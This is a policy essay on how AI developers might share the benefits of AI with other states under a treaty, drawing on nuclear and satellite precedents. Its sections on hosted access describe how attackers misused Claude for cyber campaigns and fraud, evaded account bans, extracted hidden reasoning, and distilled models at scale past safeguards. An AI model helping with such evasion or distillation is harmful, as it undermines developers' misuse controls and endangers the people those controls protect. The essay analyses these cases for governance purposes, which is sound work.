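Under the Windfall Clause, AI companies would give away part of their profits above a threshold, which Dennis and colleagues say could be a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. Suppose a company promised to give away 20 percent of its yearly profits above $1.2 trillion, roughly 1 percent of world output. It would give away $160 billion if it made $2 trillion in profit, but nothing if it made $500 billion, which is more than any company has ever made in a year.

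Companies would make the promise early, while it costs them little and nobody knows which of them will earn such profits. But a promise that may never pay out is a weak reason for a state to accept limits on its AI now. Companies might also break it, since their duties to shareholders could conflict with giving so much away. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, a cap on investors' returns with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap in 2025.

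Governments could pay sooner, by taxing AI profits or by setting up a joint fund that owns shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. The fund's payments would rise with the industry's success, partly insuring countries whose workers lose out to AI. Recipients would still have reason to doubt that the money would arrive. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023.

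The main objection to sharing money is that it can pay for chips and staff. Restricting it to health care doesn't fully solve this, because a government that receives money for vaccines can move its own vaccine budget elsewhere. How serious the problem is depends on the recipient.

Suppose a small, poor country with few AI engineers receives $50 million a year. At the price in the MIRI draft treaty, one year's payment would buy about 1,600 H100 chips, not counting the building and electricity. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations per training run in about 18 days. So even modest aid could pay for a breach of a strict treaty, if the country found someone willing to sell it the chips. It would not pay for a frontier model, since Dennis and colleagues expect leading developers to spend up to $1 billion on computing for a single training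 run by 2027. Salaries for 50 top researchers, at more than $1 million each, would also use up the whole year's payment.

Paying $50 million to a rich country such as the United Arab Emirates would add no danger, but it would not persuade the country to sign a treaty either. The sum is 0.005 percent of the $1 trillion that the Emirates has invested or promised to invest in the United States, and American export licences have limited its access to chips far more than cost has.

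The objection is strongest for countries in between, which have good engineers and can import chips but lack the funds for a large project. A payment might determine whether they go ahead with one. Money is therefore a low-risk benefit only if the treaty also requires tracking who buys chips.

### Medicines, seeds and narrow tools

Hospitals can scan patients with radioactive isotopes without owning a reactor. The most widely used medical isotope, technetium-99m, loses half its radioactivity every six hours, so hospitals rely on regular deliveries of the longer-lived material that produces it. If the United States had sent Iran isotopes instead of the Tehran Research Reactor, Iranian scientists could not have used that reactor for their plutonium experiments. But Iran would have had fewer chances to train nuclear engineers, which the Shah wanted to do.

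An AI supplier could use its own models to design a malaria drug or a drought-resistant crop and send the recipient country the result. To encourage such work, donors could offer prizes or promise in advance to buy a successful product, as Dennis and colleagues suggest. Patients benefit from the drug as much as if their country had designed it, but receiving the drug doesn't give the country the means to design others.

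Chemists can often work out what a medicine contains and copy it, which usually does more good than harm. Other products, such as software patches, need more care. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, which puts anyone who has not installed it at greater risk. Sending vaccines is safer than sending the factory that makes them, because some of the equipment and skills used there could help a biological weapons programme.

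Suppliers may not deliver what they promise. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives an example from global health, where poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually do not get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic products. A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying quantities and delivery dates. The supplier would still have a large say in which diseases and crops its AI worked on.

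A single-purpose application gives recipients more independence because they can use it whenever they like. A clinic might receive a program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. If the program was trained only on X-rays, the supplier can safely install it on the clinic's own computer. It would then work offline, which matters because about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

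If the developer built the program on a general model, the program would keep that model's other skills, so the supplier should run it on its own machines, even though the clinic would then need an internet connection. In either case the clinic would depend on the supplier for updates, for example if a new disease appeared.

### Intelsat shared satellites but not rockets

The clearest precedent for sharing a service is Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States had the technology to build a network alone, but it chose a joint one to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI),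 AI that can match the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work.

Intelsat's members contributed capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they got telephone and television links, a return on their investment, and the right to own the ground stations that sent and received signals. The network reached every inhabited continent by 1969. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from members holding another 12.5 percent.

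Intelsat did share some technology, giving members free access to its inventions and technical data. Forethought counts access to the underlying technology among the main benefits for Europe. But the United States tried to keep control of satellite-building methods and of the rockets, which could carry warheads as well as satellites.

Under the policy in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967), officials could refuse to supply other countries with complete satellites, rockets, detailed engineering drawings, production methods and launches if the buyer planned to use them in ways that conflicted with the single global system. Officials could investigate the buyer's purpose rather than take its word for it. These limits did not apply to ground stations or ordinary scientific publications. The memorandum also encouraged selected allies to use American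 military satellites so that they would not develop their own.

France and West Germany built the communications satellite Symphonie anyway. They had no European rocket ready to launch it, and NASA agreed to do so only if they did not use it commercially, according to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that the French space official Hubert Curien later said Symphonie had helped lead to the decision to create the European rocket Ariane. Ariane first flew in 1979.

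American control of launches therefore lasted about 15 years after Intelsat began, and the restrictions gave Europe an extra reason to end it. European governments were already working on rockets before Intelsat existed, so they might have built their own launcher anyway. A recipient with less industry would probably have depended on American launches for much longer.

An AI version of Intelsat could share hosted models and let members build their own applications, much as Intelsat's members built ground stations. It should be more careful with technical data than Intelsat was. Most of Intelsat's data did little to help a country without rockets launch a satellite, whereas an improved training method can help anyone who has enough chips. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founding members, and acknowledges that AGI would have much greater military importance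 than communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also draws heavily on Intelsat, but favours giving the project a monopoly on AGI in law or in practice, although Intelsat's own near-monopoly lasted little more than a decade.

### How hosted access works

Using a model on a supplier's machines is much like importing electricity. Italy closed its last nuclear power stations by 1990 and buys power from France, which generates most of its electricity in reactors. Italy gets the energy, while the reactors and used fuel stay in France. A country that imports reactor fuel gets more than one that imports electricity, because it runs its own reactors and may stockpile fuel or draw on an international fuel bank if deliveries stop. A customer of a hosted model has no comparable reserve if the supplier cuts off access.

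Suppose a health ministry gets hosted access, and one of its doctors wants to ask how to treat a farmer poisoned by pesticide. The supplier first has to open an account for the ministry. It may ask only for contact and payment details for ordinary use, but it can require official documents and the users' names for sensitive functions. It then issues a secret key, which the ministry's software attaches to every request.

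When the doctor's question arrives, the supplier's computers check the key and whether the ministry has reached its rate limit, the most it can use in a given period. In January 2025, for example, Google's free API access to Gemini 1.5 Pro allowed 50 requests a day and 32,000 tokens a minute. A low limit makes it harder to collect answers in bulk, but a national health service would need a much higher one.

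Next, a filter, often a smaller AI model, checks the question for signs of dangerous use. It might misjudge this question because some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents. A good filter would allow a question about treatment and block one about making the poison stronger. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer, unless its training leads it to refuse. Another filter can check the answer and stop it partway through. The doctor receives only text, and the weights stay on the supplier's machines.

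The supplier also records which account sent each request, when, and how much it used, and may keep the text for a time. Its staff can use these records to notice patterns that a single request wouldn't reveal. An account that asks about a pesticide's chemistry, then where to buy the ingredients, then how to spread the result over a crowd, deserves attention even if each question looks innocent. The supplier can then slow the account down, remove some functions or cancel the key. It cannot take back answers already given, and users may find ways around its checks.

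The same records could expose patients' details or an outbreak the ministry has not yet announced. A recipient could insist that the supplier delete the text immediately, but the supplier would then have less evidence of misuse.

Hosted access is cheap to provide. Dennis and colleagues estimated in January 2025 that moderate use of a leading model, meaning a million tokens of questions and a million of answers each month, cost about $18 a month. That was about 17 percent of monthly output per head in Ethiopia, so few people there could have paid for it themselves, but a supplier could have covered 1,000 such users for $216,000 a year, less than 1 percent of the price of 1,000 H100 chips. Hosted access also comes closer than other ways of sharing a powerful general model to meeting O'Keefe's condition that a recipient should not be able to defect and keep the shared assets. A state that broke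 the agreement would lose access to the model and keep only the answers it had already received.

### Different access to the same model

Developers already vary these controls from customer to customer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. A supplier that does this doesn't have to train a weaker model for users it trusts less, and it can expand or restrict a customer's access without replacing the model.

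OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests about attacking computers. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. Under a treaty, a health ministry could use the public version for translation and planning, and the country's cyber-defence team could apply separately for the functions that find software flaws.

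At least one foreign government body has had access beyond the public version. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. But the institute was assessing what the model could do, and permission to test a model is not a right to use it for national defence.

A recipient that wanted such a right would need to know who could end it. If OpenAI could do so alone, a state that had kept all its promises might lose access because of a commercial dispute or an order from the US government. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn more generally that benefit sharing can deepen poorer countries' dependence on the United States and China. But if the recipient had to agree before losing access, the supplier could not act quickly against misuse. Intelsat's voting rules suggest a compromise in which the supplier could suspend access at once but would have to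 restore it unless enough other members voted to confirm the suspension.

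## Whether hosted access keeps capability with the supplier

Suspending a recipient's access protects the supplier only if the answers already sent don't contain the capability, as is the case with a program that reads X-rays. But a general model can discuss nerve agents as well as pesticides, and it can produce code and worked reasoning, which are useful for building AI. Without the supplier's weights, a recipient could still get harmful help directly, train its own model on the answers, or use the hosted model to do the engineering work for a new one.

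### When the answer does the harm

The fullest public evidence on how well filters and monitoring work comes from a supplier, Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the operations had ties to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, among other places.

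In several cyber cases, Anthropic stopped the attackers only after they had done serious damage. A group it links to Russian espionage used Anthropic's Claude models to run much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks largely without human involvement. By September 2026, it was finding the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone.

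In biology, the results were better in the areas Anthropic had designed its filters to cover. The filters blocked every request related to a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily. A researcher planning risky bird flu experiments could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that help limited. But Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application on viruses in the smallpox family in about an hour, and the filters did little to hinder two projects on toxins. All this work could have medical uses, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

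Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot allow beneficial biology research while preventing harm, because they cannot reliably identify a user's intent. It thinks the most advanced biology functions can be offered safely only to users it has vetted. Vetting would help less under a treaty, because the user might be a government. Four of the five biology cases involved state-backed research or laboratories, but so would much of an honest recipient's health research, so state backing would not be a reliable sign of misuse.

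A message can also look innocent when it is part of a harmful operation. In April 2026, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. No single conversation revealed the deception. Bans don't always last. After Anthropic shut down a service that resold Claude to virologists, its operator returned within days.

Anthropic chose these cases and can only report misuse it caught, so the cases can't be used to estimate what share of misuse goes undetected. They do show that an account ban stops later requests but doesn't undo harm already done. The attackers kept the stolen records, even though the model they used in the theft stayed on machines the supplier controlled.

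### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on a stronger model's answers. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning. For example, a student learns more from every step of a mathematics solution than from the final answer alone. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but most American suppliers forbid customers to build competing models this way.

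OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing so in January 2025. It raised the matter again in a letter to a congressional committee in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. That month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic's September report named more developers and gave much larger figures. The table counts exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer.

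| Developer | Anthropic's figure in February 2026 | Anthropic's figure in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

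Collecting answers on this scale is cheap. If each of Alibaba's exchanges had 1,000 tokens in the question and 1,000 in the answer, they would cost about $2.7 million at the January 2025 price of $18 for a million question tokens plus a million answer tokens. The answers would come to 151 billion tokens, or less than 1 percent of the largest known training sets. They could add a great deal to the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, but they could not replace its general training.

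Three American security agencies made a broader accusation in September 2026. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have made distillation the core of their strategy for developing AI, and the Chinese government probably knows about it.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that the ministry also said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". In at least one reported case, the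 American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data, according to a South China Morning Post story cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

These replies are mainly about fairness. If distillation is as common as the ministry says, that supports the technical point that capability can pass through a model's answers.

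The figures deserve some caution. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a study from an American think tank focused on technological competition, notes that nobody has independently verified the volumes. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues for export controls against China. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both well after R1. DeepSeek could only have used them after that period, perhaps for later versions of V3.

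### How much ability passes

Early experiments suggested that a model trained on a stronger model's answers mostly picks up its style. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. People often rated the smaller models' answers as highly as ChatGPT's own, but on tests of knowledge and reasoning the models improved little except at the kinds of task covered in their training.

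Student models learned reasoning much better once they could see the teacher's steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's own R1. This student solved about 73 percent of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 80 percent for R1. The same Alibaba model solved only 47 percent when DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning, so that the model learned from its own attempts.

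The student in that experiment was already a capable model, and DeepSeek had full access to the teacher's reasoning. A recipient that has weak models and sees only final answers would probably gain less. But the experiment used only 800,000 examples, and Anthropic attributes nearly 190 times as many exchanges to Alibaba.

Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and similar skills from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cyber even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because, it says, general reasoning improves performance at almost everything. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the distilled model. Anthropic published no test scores, so outsiders can't judge how large the effect is. If Anthropic is right, filtering out dangerous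 questions is not enough, because a recipient could gain some of the dangerous ability from harmless ones.

Distillation's contribution to China's overall progress is harder to measure. On a combined index of more than 50 tests, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. The gap had widened to about 9 points by November 2025. SCSP notes that these scores can't show how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from good Chinese engineering. The gap also narrowed well before the largest distillation campaigns that Anthropic has reported, although earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

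### Defences and what they cost an honest recipient

Banning accounts has been the weakest defence. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another pool. Hiding the model's reasoning has worked somewhat better. Claude now gives users only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full text. One developer made more than 12,000 attempts to extract the full text. Most failed, but the developer used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

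Stronger safeguards on a particular skill can also make it harder to copy. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, so the safeguards did less to protect the industry than to protect Fable. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say, however, that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

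Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public. Restricting access therefore looks like the most effective defence, though it also shares the least. It works only if approved users do not pass on the model's answers. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it did not have to query the model to get them.

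A treaty recipient would be easier to watch than these companies in one respect, because the supplier would know who it was. But if 10,000 doctors each asked 20 questions a day, a health ministry would collect 73 million exchanges a year through ordinary use, almost half the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The ministry would also have a good reason to keep them as medical records. If it later used them to train a medical model, the supplier would have seen nothing unusual, because it monitors the questions but not what happens to the answers. To enforce a ban on such training, somebody would have to inspect the recipient's own computers.

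Some of the recommended defences would be unacceptable in a treaty. The American agencies suggest that suppliers move suspected distillers to weaker models without telling them, and secretly alter answers once the abuse is confirmed, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). That may be fair to a company using stolen credit cards, but a hospital wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse advice without knowing it. A recipient should insist that a supplier who suspects abuse slow or suspend access openly instead.

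### A hosted model as an engineer

A model that can do AI research could help its user build another model without distillation. The user might ask it to find errors in training software, prepare data or work out why a training run failed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. An agent-workday is eight hours of work by a model that works through a task on its own. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

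Over the previous six months, OpenAI's researchers still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also set priorities and judged the results. The company expects computing power to limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

Anthropic published a different measure the same month, the R&D Automation Index. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means the model can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. The company calls the index a prototype and compiled it from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI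 surging?*.

Both companies measured their own products and benefit commercially if people think those products can do research. They also employ many of the world's best AI engineers, who know what to ask for and can spot a bad result. A ministry with a small technical team would get less from the same service.

Outside researchers have tested whether agents can do original research with much less guidance. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

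The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents drew conclusions from small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying a better one. They also left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

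The study was small, and its reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Suppliers have since released stronger models. Still, Kirgis and colleagues provide the best independent reason to doubt that an agent can yet replace a research team.

That should only partly reassure a supplier, because a country can build its own model by following published methods, without original research, and agents are already good at following such methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

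Hosted models may even supply some of the tacit knowledge that nuclear engineers had to learn from one another. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI's models may have learned partly from the company's internal records, so outsiders might get worse advice.

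This help would cost far less than hiring people. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of model access a day at public prices. Fifty engineers who each used $600 a day would spend $7.5 million over a 250-day working year, while 50 top researchers would cost at least $50 million at the salaries mentioned earlier. The engineers would still need good judgement of their own and chips to train the model on.

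Chinese developers are already using hosted models this way. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training systems and study new model designs, while SenseTime used it to start and monitor training runs. A supplier's model can therefore end up doing skilled work for a competitor the supplier has tried to exclude. Both companies already had experienced engineers, so these cases don't show what a beginner could achieve.

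### Crop forecasts, cyber defence and a national model

The best defence of hosted access starts with a comparison to imported electricity, which a country can use to run centrifuges but which doesn't teach anyone how to build them. Imported reactor fuel is similar. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which partners receive fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. AI answers are different because they can be lessons, software or training data. Even so, a defender can argue that the supplier of a hosted model can see what a user is doing, slow it down and stop it, none of which is possible after sharing the weights.

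There is some evidence that suppliers can supervise hosted access. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and traced other campaigns to particular companies. But Alibaba still reached nearly three million exchanges a day at its peak. Supervision worked better for identifying users than for stopping them quickly, and its value to a treaty depends on what the recipient asks for.

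Suppose an agriculture ministry wants weekly harvest forecasts for 500 districts. The supplier can build an application that accepts weather and crop data and returns only numbers, so nobody at the ministry can ask about anything else. The ministry could train a small forecasting model on the 26,000 forecasts it would receive in a year, but that model would save it money without endangering anyone. Hosted access therefore keeps the dangerous capability with the supplier in this case.

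The ministry then asks for a tool to find flaws in the government's software. The supplier could require proof that the government owns or runs whatever the tool examines. But governments often use the same operating systems and network equipment, so a flaw found on the ministry's computers may also exist on a neighbouring country's. The search would look defensive to the supplier even if the ministry passed the results to its intelligence service.

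If the supplier later ended access, the ministry could no longer use the tool to find flaws. It would keep those already found, but they would lose their value as software makers fixed them. The supplier could limit the damage by reporting each flaw to the maker first and giving the ministry only the repair, though the ministry might urgently need to defend its systems before a repair was ready. The supplier keeps the ability to find flaws, but the ministry can still do serious harm with the flaws it has received. Keeping the weights with the supplier is therefore not a sufficient reason to approve the request.

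Finally, the ministry asks for help to train a national model. It wants the hosted model to prepare texts in the local language, write worked answers, repair the training software and monitor the training run. Here, providing a service also transfers capability, because the service is meant to create a capability that the ministry will own. The supplier can see, slow or stop the work only until the training ends. After that, the ministry has weights that the supplier never held, and cancelling its access to the hosted model would not affect them.

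The request may still be safe to grant. Adapting a modest open-weight model to the local language would add little danger, because the country could probably do it alone. Helping to train a model close to the frontier would be much more serious if the country also had the chips. A supplier should judge such a request by the resulting model, as if it were sharing that model's weights.

The supplier might not recognise a request for help with AI research, however. A ministry could submit the work in pieces, and an error in training software can look like an error in any other program. OpenAI has sorted its own agents' work by stage of AI research, so a supplier could probably look for the same stages in a recipient's requests, but it would have to read a great deal of a foreign government's work to do so.

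## Why recipient states want their own capability

A supplier can end hosted access whenever it chooses, which protects the supplier but puts the recipient at risk. A government whose hospitals depend on a foreign model may therefore ask for chips, weights or training even if it has no interest in weapons.

Suppliers would rather offer a recipient state assured supply, a guarantee that it will keep getting a product or service that others make. The alternative is indigenous capability, the state's ability to produce the technology under its own control. The usual argument for assured supply comes from nuclear energy. A peaceful state wants electricity, and centrifuges are only one way to get reactor fuel. If others reliably sell it fuel at the market price, its own enrichment plant costs money and worries its neighbours without producing any more power. A state that refuses a good guarantee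 must then want something else, perhaps a bomb. If this argument is right, honest recipients of AI would settle for hosted access, and the critics' fifth premise, that recipients would accept no safe form of sharing, would be false.

Cost only partly discourages states from enriching their own uranium. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study from about 2010 by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), estimated that a newcomer to enrichment would start several decades behind the best centrifuge technology and would probably pay more for its own enriched uranium than for imports. But fuel makes up only a few percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a state that has spent billions of dollars on a reactor can afford overpriced fuel if that keeps the reactor running.

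### A fuel bank without customers

In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that the main nuclear exporters guarantee reactor fuel at a reasonable price to states that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also wanted the exporters to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants. Non-supplier states and some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected strongly.

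Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had suggested a more even-handed plan in 2003 that would place all enrichment and reprocessing plants under multinational control, including those the suppliers already had. Governments and companies preferred less demanding schemes. An earlier UNIDIR study of 12 proposals found that most covered only fuel supply. It also found that prospective customers were lukewarm and often saw the schemes as a way to deny them technology.

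One of these proposals became a real fuel bank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, organised the funding, Kazakhstan provided the site, and the IAEA owns the uranium. Guinnessy (2017), in *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium*, reported the agency's hope that the bank would deter countries from building their own enrichment plants. It received its first uranium in October 2019, and the IAEA says the full stock could power a large city for three years. A state can apply if its supply has failed and it cannot buy fuel elsewhere. It does not have to give up enrichment.

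The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant that stores the fuel, no state has ever asked for any of it. The bank exists for emergencies and the ordinary market has worked well, so the lack of requests does not make it a failure. But there is also no sign that the bank has changed any government's plans. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, had predicted this, asking, "Whose behaviour then will the fuel bank change?" He argued that countries that obey the NPT can already buy fuel, and that governments that want weapons will dismiss any guarantee as unreliable.

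The guarantee is also incomplete. The bank holds enriched uranium, but a reactor needs fuel assemblies made to its design, and these typically take 12 to 18 months to make and deliver. A guarantee of hosted AI could have a similar gap. If one supplier withdrew and another replaced it, a health ministry might need months to adapt and test its software before doctors could rely on the new model.

### The right to a full fuel cycle

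Many developing countries opposed the fuel schemes on principle. When the IAEA's board discussed three of them in June 2009, many non-supplier states did not support them. The board adopted three supply schemes by vote in 2010 and 2011. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT responded in *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2013) that the agency should decide such matters by consensus. The group also claimed that each state's rights under Article IV include "a full national nuclear fuel cycle", and it rejected attempts to discourage any peaceful activity because of its supposed sensitivity.

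Article IV of the NPT does not mention enrichment, and the United States has long denied that the article creates a specific right to enrich. Even so, the Non-Aligned Movement complained again at the 2026 review conference that export controls unduly restrict developing countries' access to peaceful nuclear technology.

UNIDIR traces the suspicion of fuel banks, even one that takes away no rights, partly to Bush's proposal and a later American plan that at first divided the world into "fuel cycle states" and "reactor states". Customers concluded that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one. In 2006 South Africa's energy minister warned of a new cartel of suppliers. Her warning is hard to dismiss as cover for a bomb project, because South Africa had dismantled its own nuclear weapons.

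### Eurodif and the failed fuel swap

Iran's favourite evidence against assured supply is its experience with Eurodif, a company that enriched uranium in France for several countries. In 1974 the Shah's government lent $1 billion towards its plant. Three years later Iran agreed to pay another $180 million for a 10 percent share, which entitled it to 10 percent of the uranium. After the 1979 revolution, the new government withdrew from the agreement and demanded its loan back. The two sides settled in 1991, and Iran received $1.6 billion including interest. But Iran also wanted its uranium, and Eurodif refused to deliver any, saying that the supply contract had expired in 1990.

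Iran's grievance over Eurodif is weaker than its officials suggest, because Iran pulled out first and had no working power reactor that needed the fuel. But its experience did show how little a minority share can be worth. France owned most of the company, French law governed it, and the technology never left France.

UNIDIR found only one other political interruption of nuclear fuel supply up to 2010. After India's 1974 test, the United States briefly postponed deliveries to all its customers, including those with no connection to India. The suppliers did not all act together in either case.

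Eurodif mattered again in 2009, when the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, was running low on fuel. Under an American-backed plan, Iran would send about 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium abroad. This was most of its stock, and roughly enough for one bomb if enriched further. Russia would enrich the uranium to just under 20 percent, and France would make it into fuel and return it about a year later. The plan would have kept the reactor running while leaving Iran with too little uranium to build a bomb quickly.

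Iranian negotiators seemed to accept this in October 2009, but Tehran then insisted on handing over the uranium only as it received the finished fuel, on Iranian soil. Its officials cited Eurodif as a reason not to trust France. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent itself. That May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to deposit 1,200 kg in Turkey, which would return the uranium if the fuel did not arrive. By then Iran's stock had roughly doubled, so it would still have had enough for a bomb after the deposit, and it intended to keep enriching. The United States rejected the deal and won new UN sanctions in June.

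Either fear of being cheated or a wish to keep a weapons option would explain Iran's refusal to hand over its uranium first. Western governments took the refusal as evidence of bad faith, while Iran treated the sanctions as proof that it had been right to distrust them.

### Six motives for the same request

UNIDIR lists several peaceful reasons for building an enrichment plant, including fear of losing supply, hope of profit and national prestige. The table adds others from the nuclear and AI debates and shows which of them a guarantee could satisfy.

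| Motive | What the state wants from AI | Whether assured supply could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a cut-off | Public services that keep working in a dispute | Yes, if the state believes the guarantee |
| Price | Lower bills, especially for heavy use | Yes |
| Industrial learning | Local engineers and companies that can build AI | No |
| Prestige | A national model it can show the world | Rarely |
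| Equality of status | The same rights as the leading states | Only if it also shares in decisions |
| A weapons option | Cyber or military capability under its own control | No |

Real programmes have a mix of these motives, which can change over time. Brazil's navy began enriching uranium in a secret programme under military rule. Today Brazil enriches part of the fuel for its power reactors under international inspection, and the navy wants nuclear-powered submarines. UNIDIR names Brazil among the states that have refused the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's stronger inspection agreement. A foreign analyst could find evidence in this history for every motive in the table except perhaps price.

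A request for capability is therefore weak evidence of what a government intends. Suppose five of 100 states want a weapons option and all five ask for their own enrichment plants, while 30 of the other 95 ask for peaceful reasons. Only five of the 35 requests, or about 14 percent, come from states that want the option. Knowing that a state has asked nearly triples the chance that it wants the option, up from 5 percent, but it probably still doesn't.

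A state's response to a good offer is better evidence of its motive. If a government says it fears a cut-off but turns down a guarantee that would plainly protect it, its stated motive looks doubtful. The fuel swap was a poor test because Iran would have had to give up its uranium about a year before it got any fuel.

A state may accept an assured supply of reactor fuel and still want its own AI. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel, and it now runs four South Korean reactors on imported fuel. But it has also been training its own Falcon language models since 2023, as well as buying American chips. An enrichment plant would have saved the country little money and alarmed its allies, whereas an AI industry could help it live without oil revenue.

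### Sovereign AI programmes

Wiaterek and Snoeij wrote in April 2025 that countries outside the rich world mainly want control over AI for their own development and "sovereignty as AI economies". Leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa, also stressed digital sovereignty in a July 2025 statement on AI. At the AI summit India hosted in February 2026, Prime Minister Narendra Modi named national sovereignty as one of his five principles for AI.

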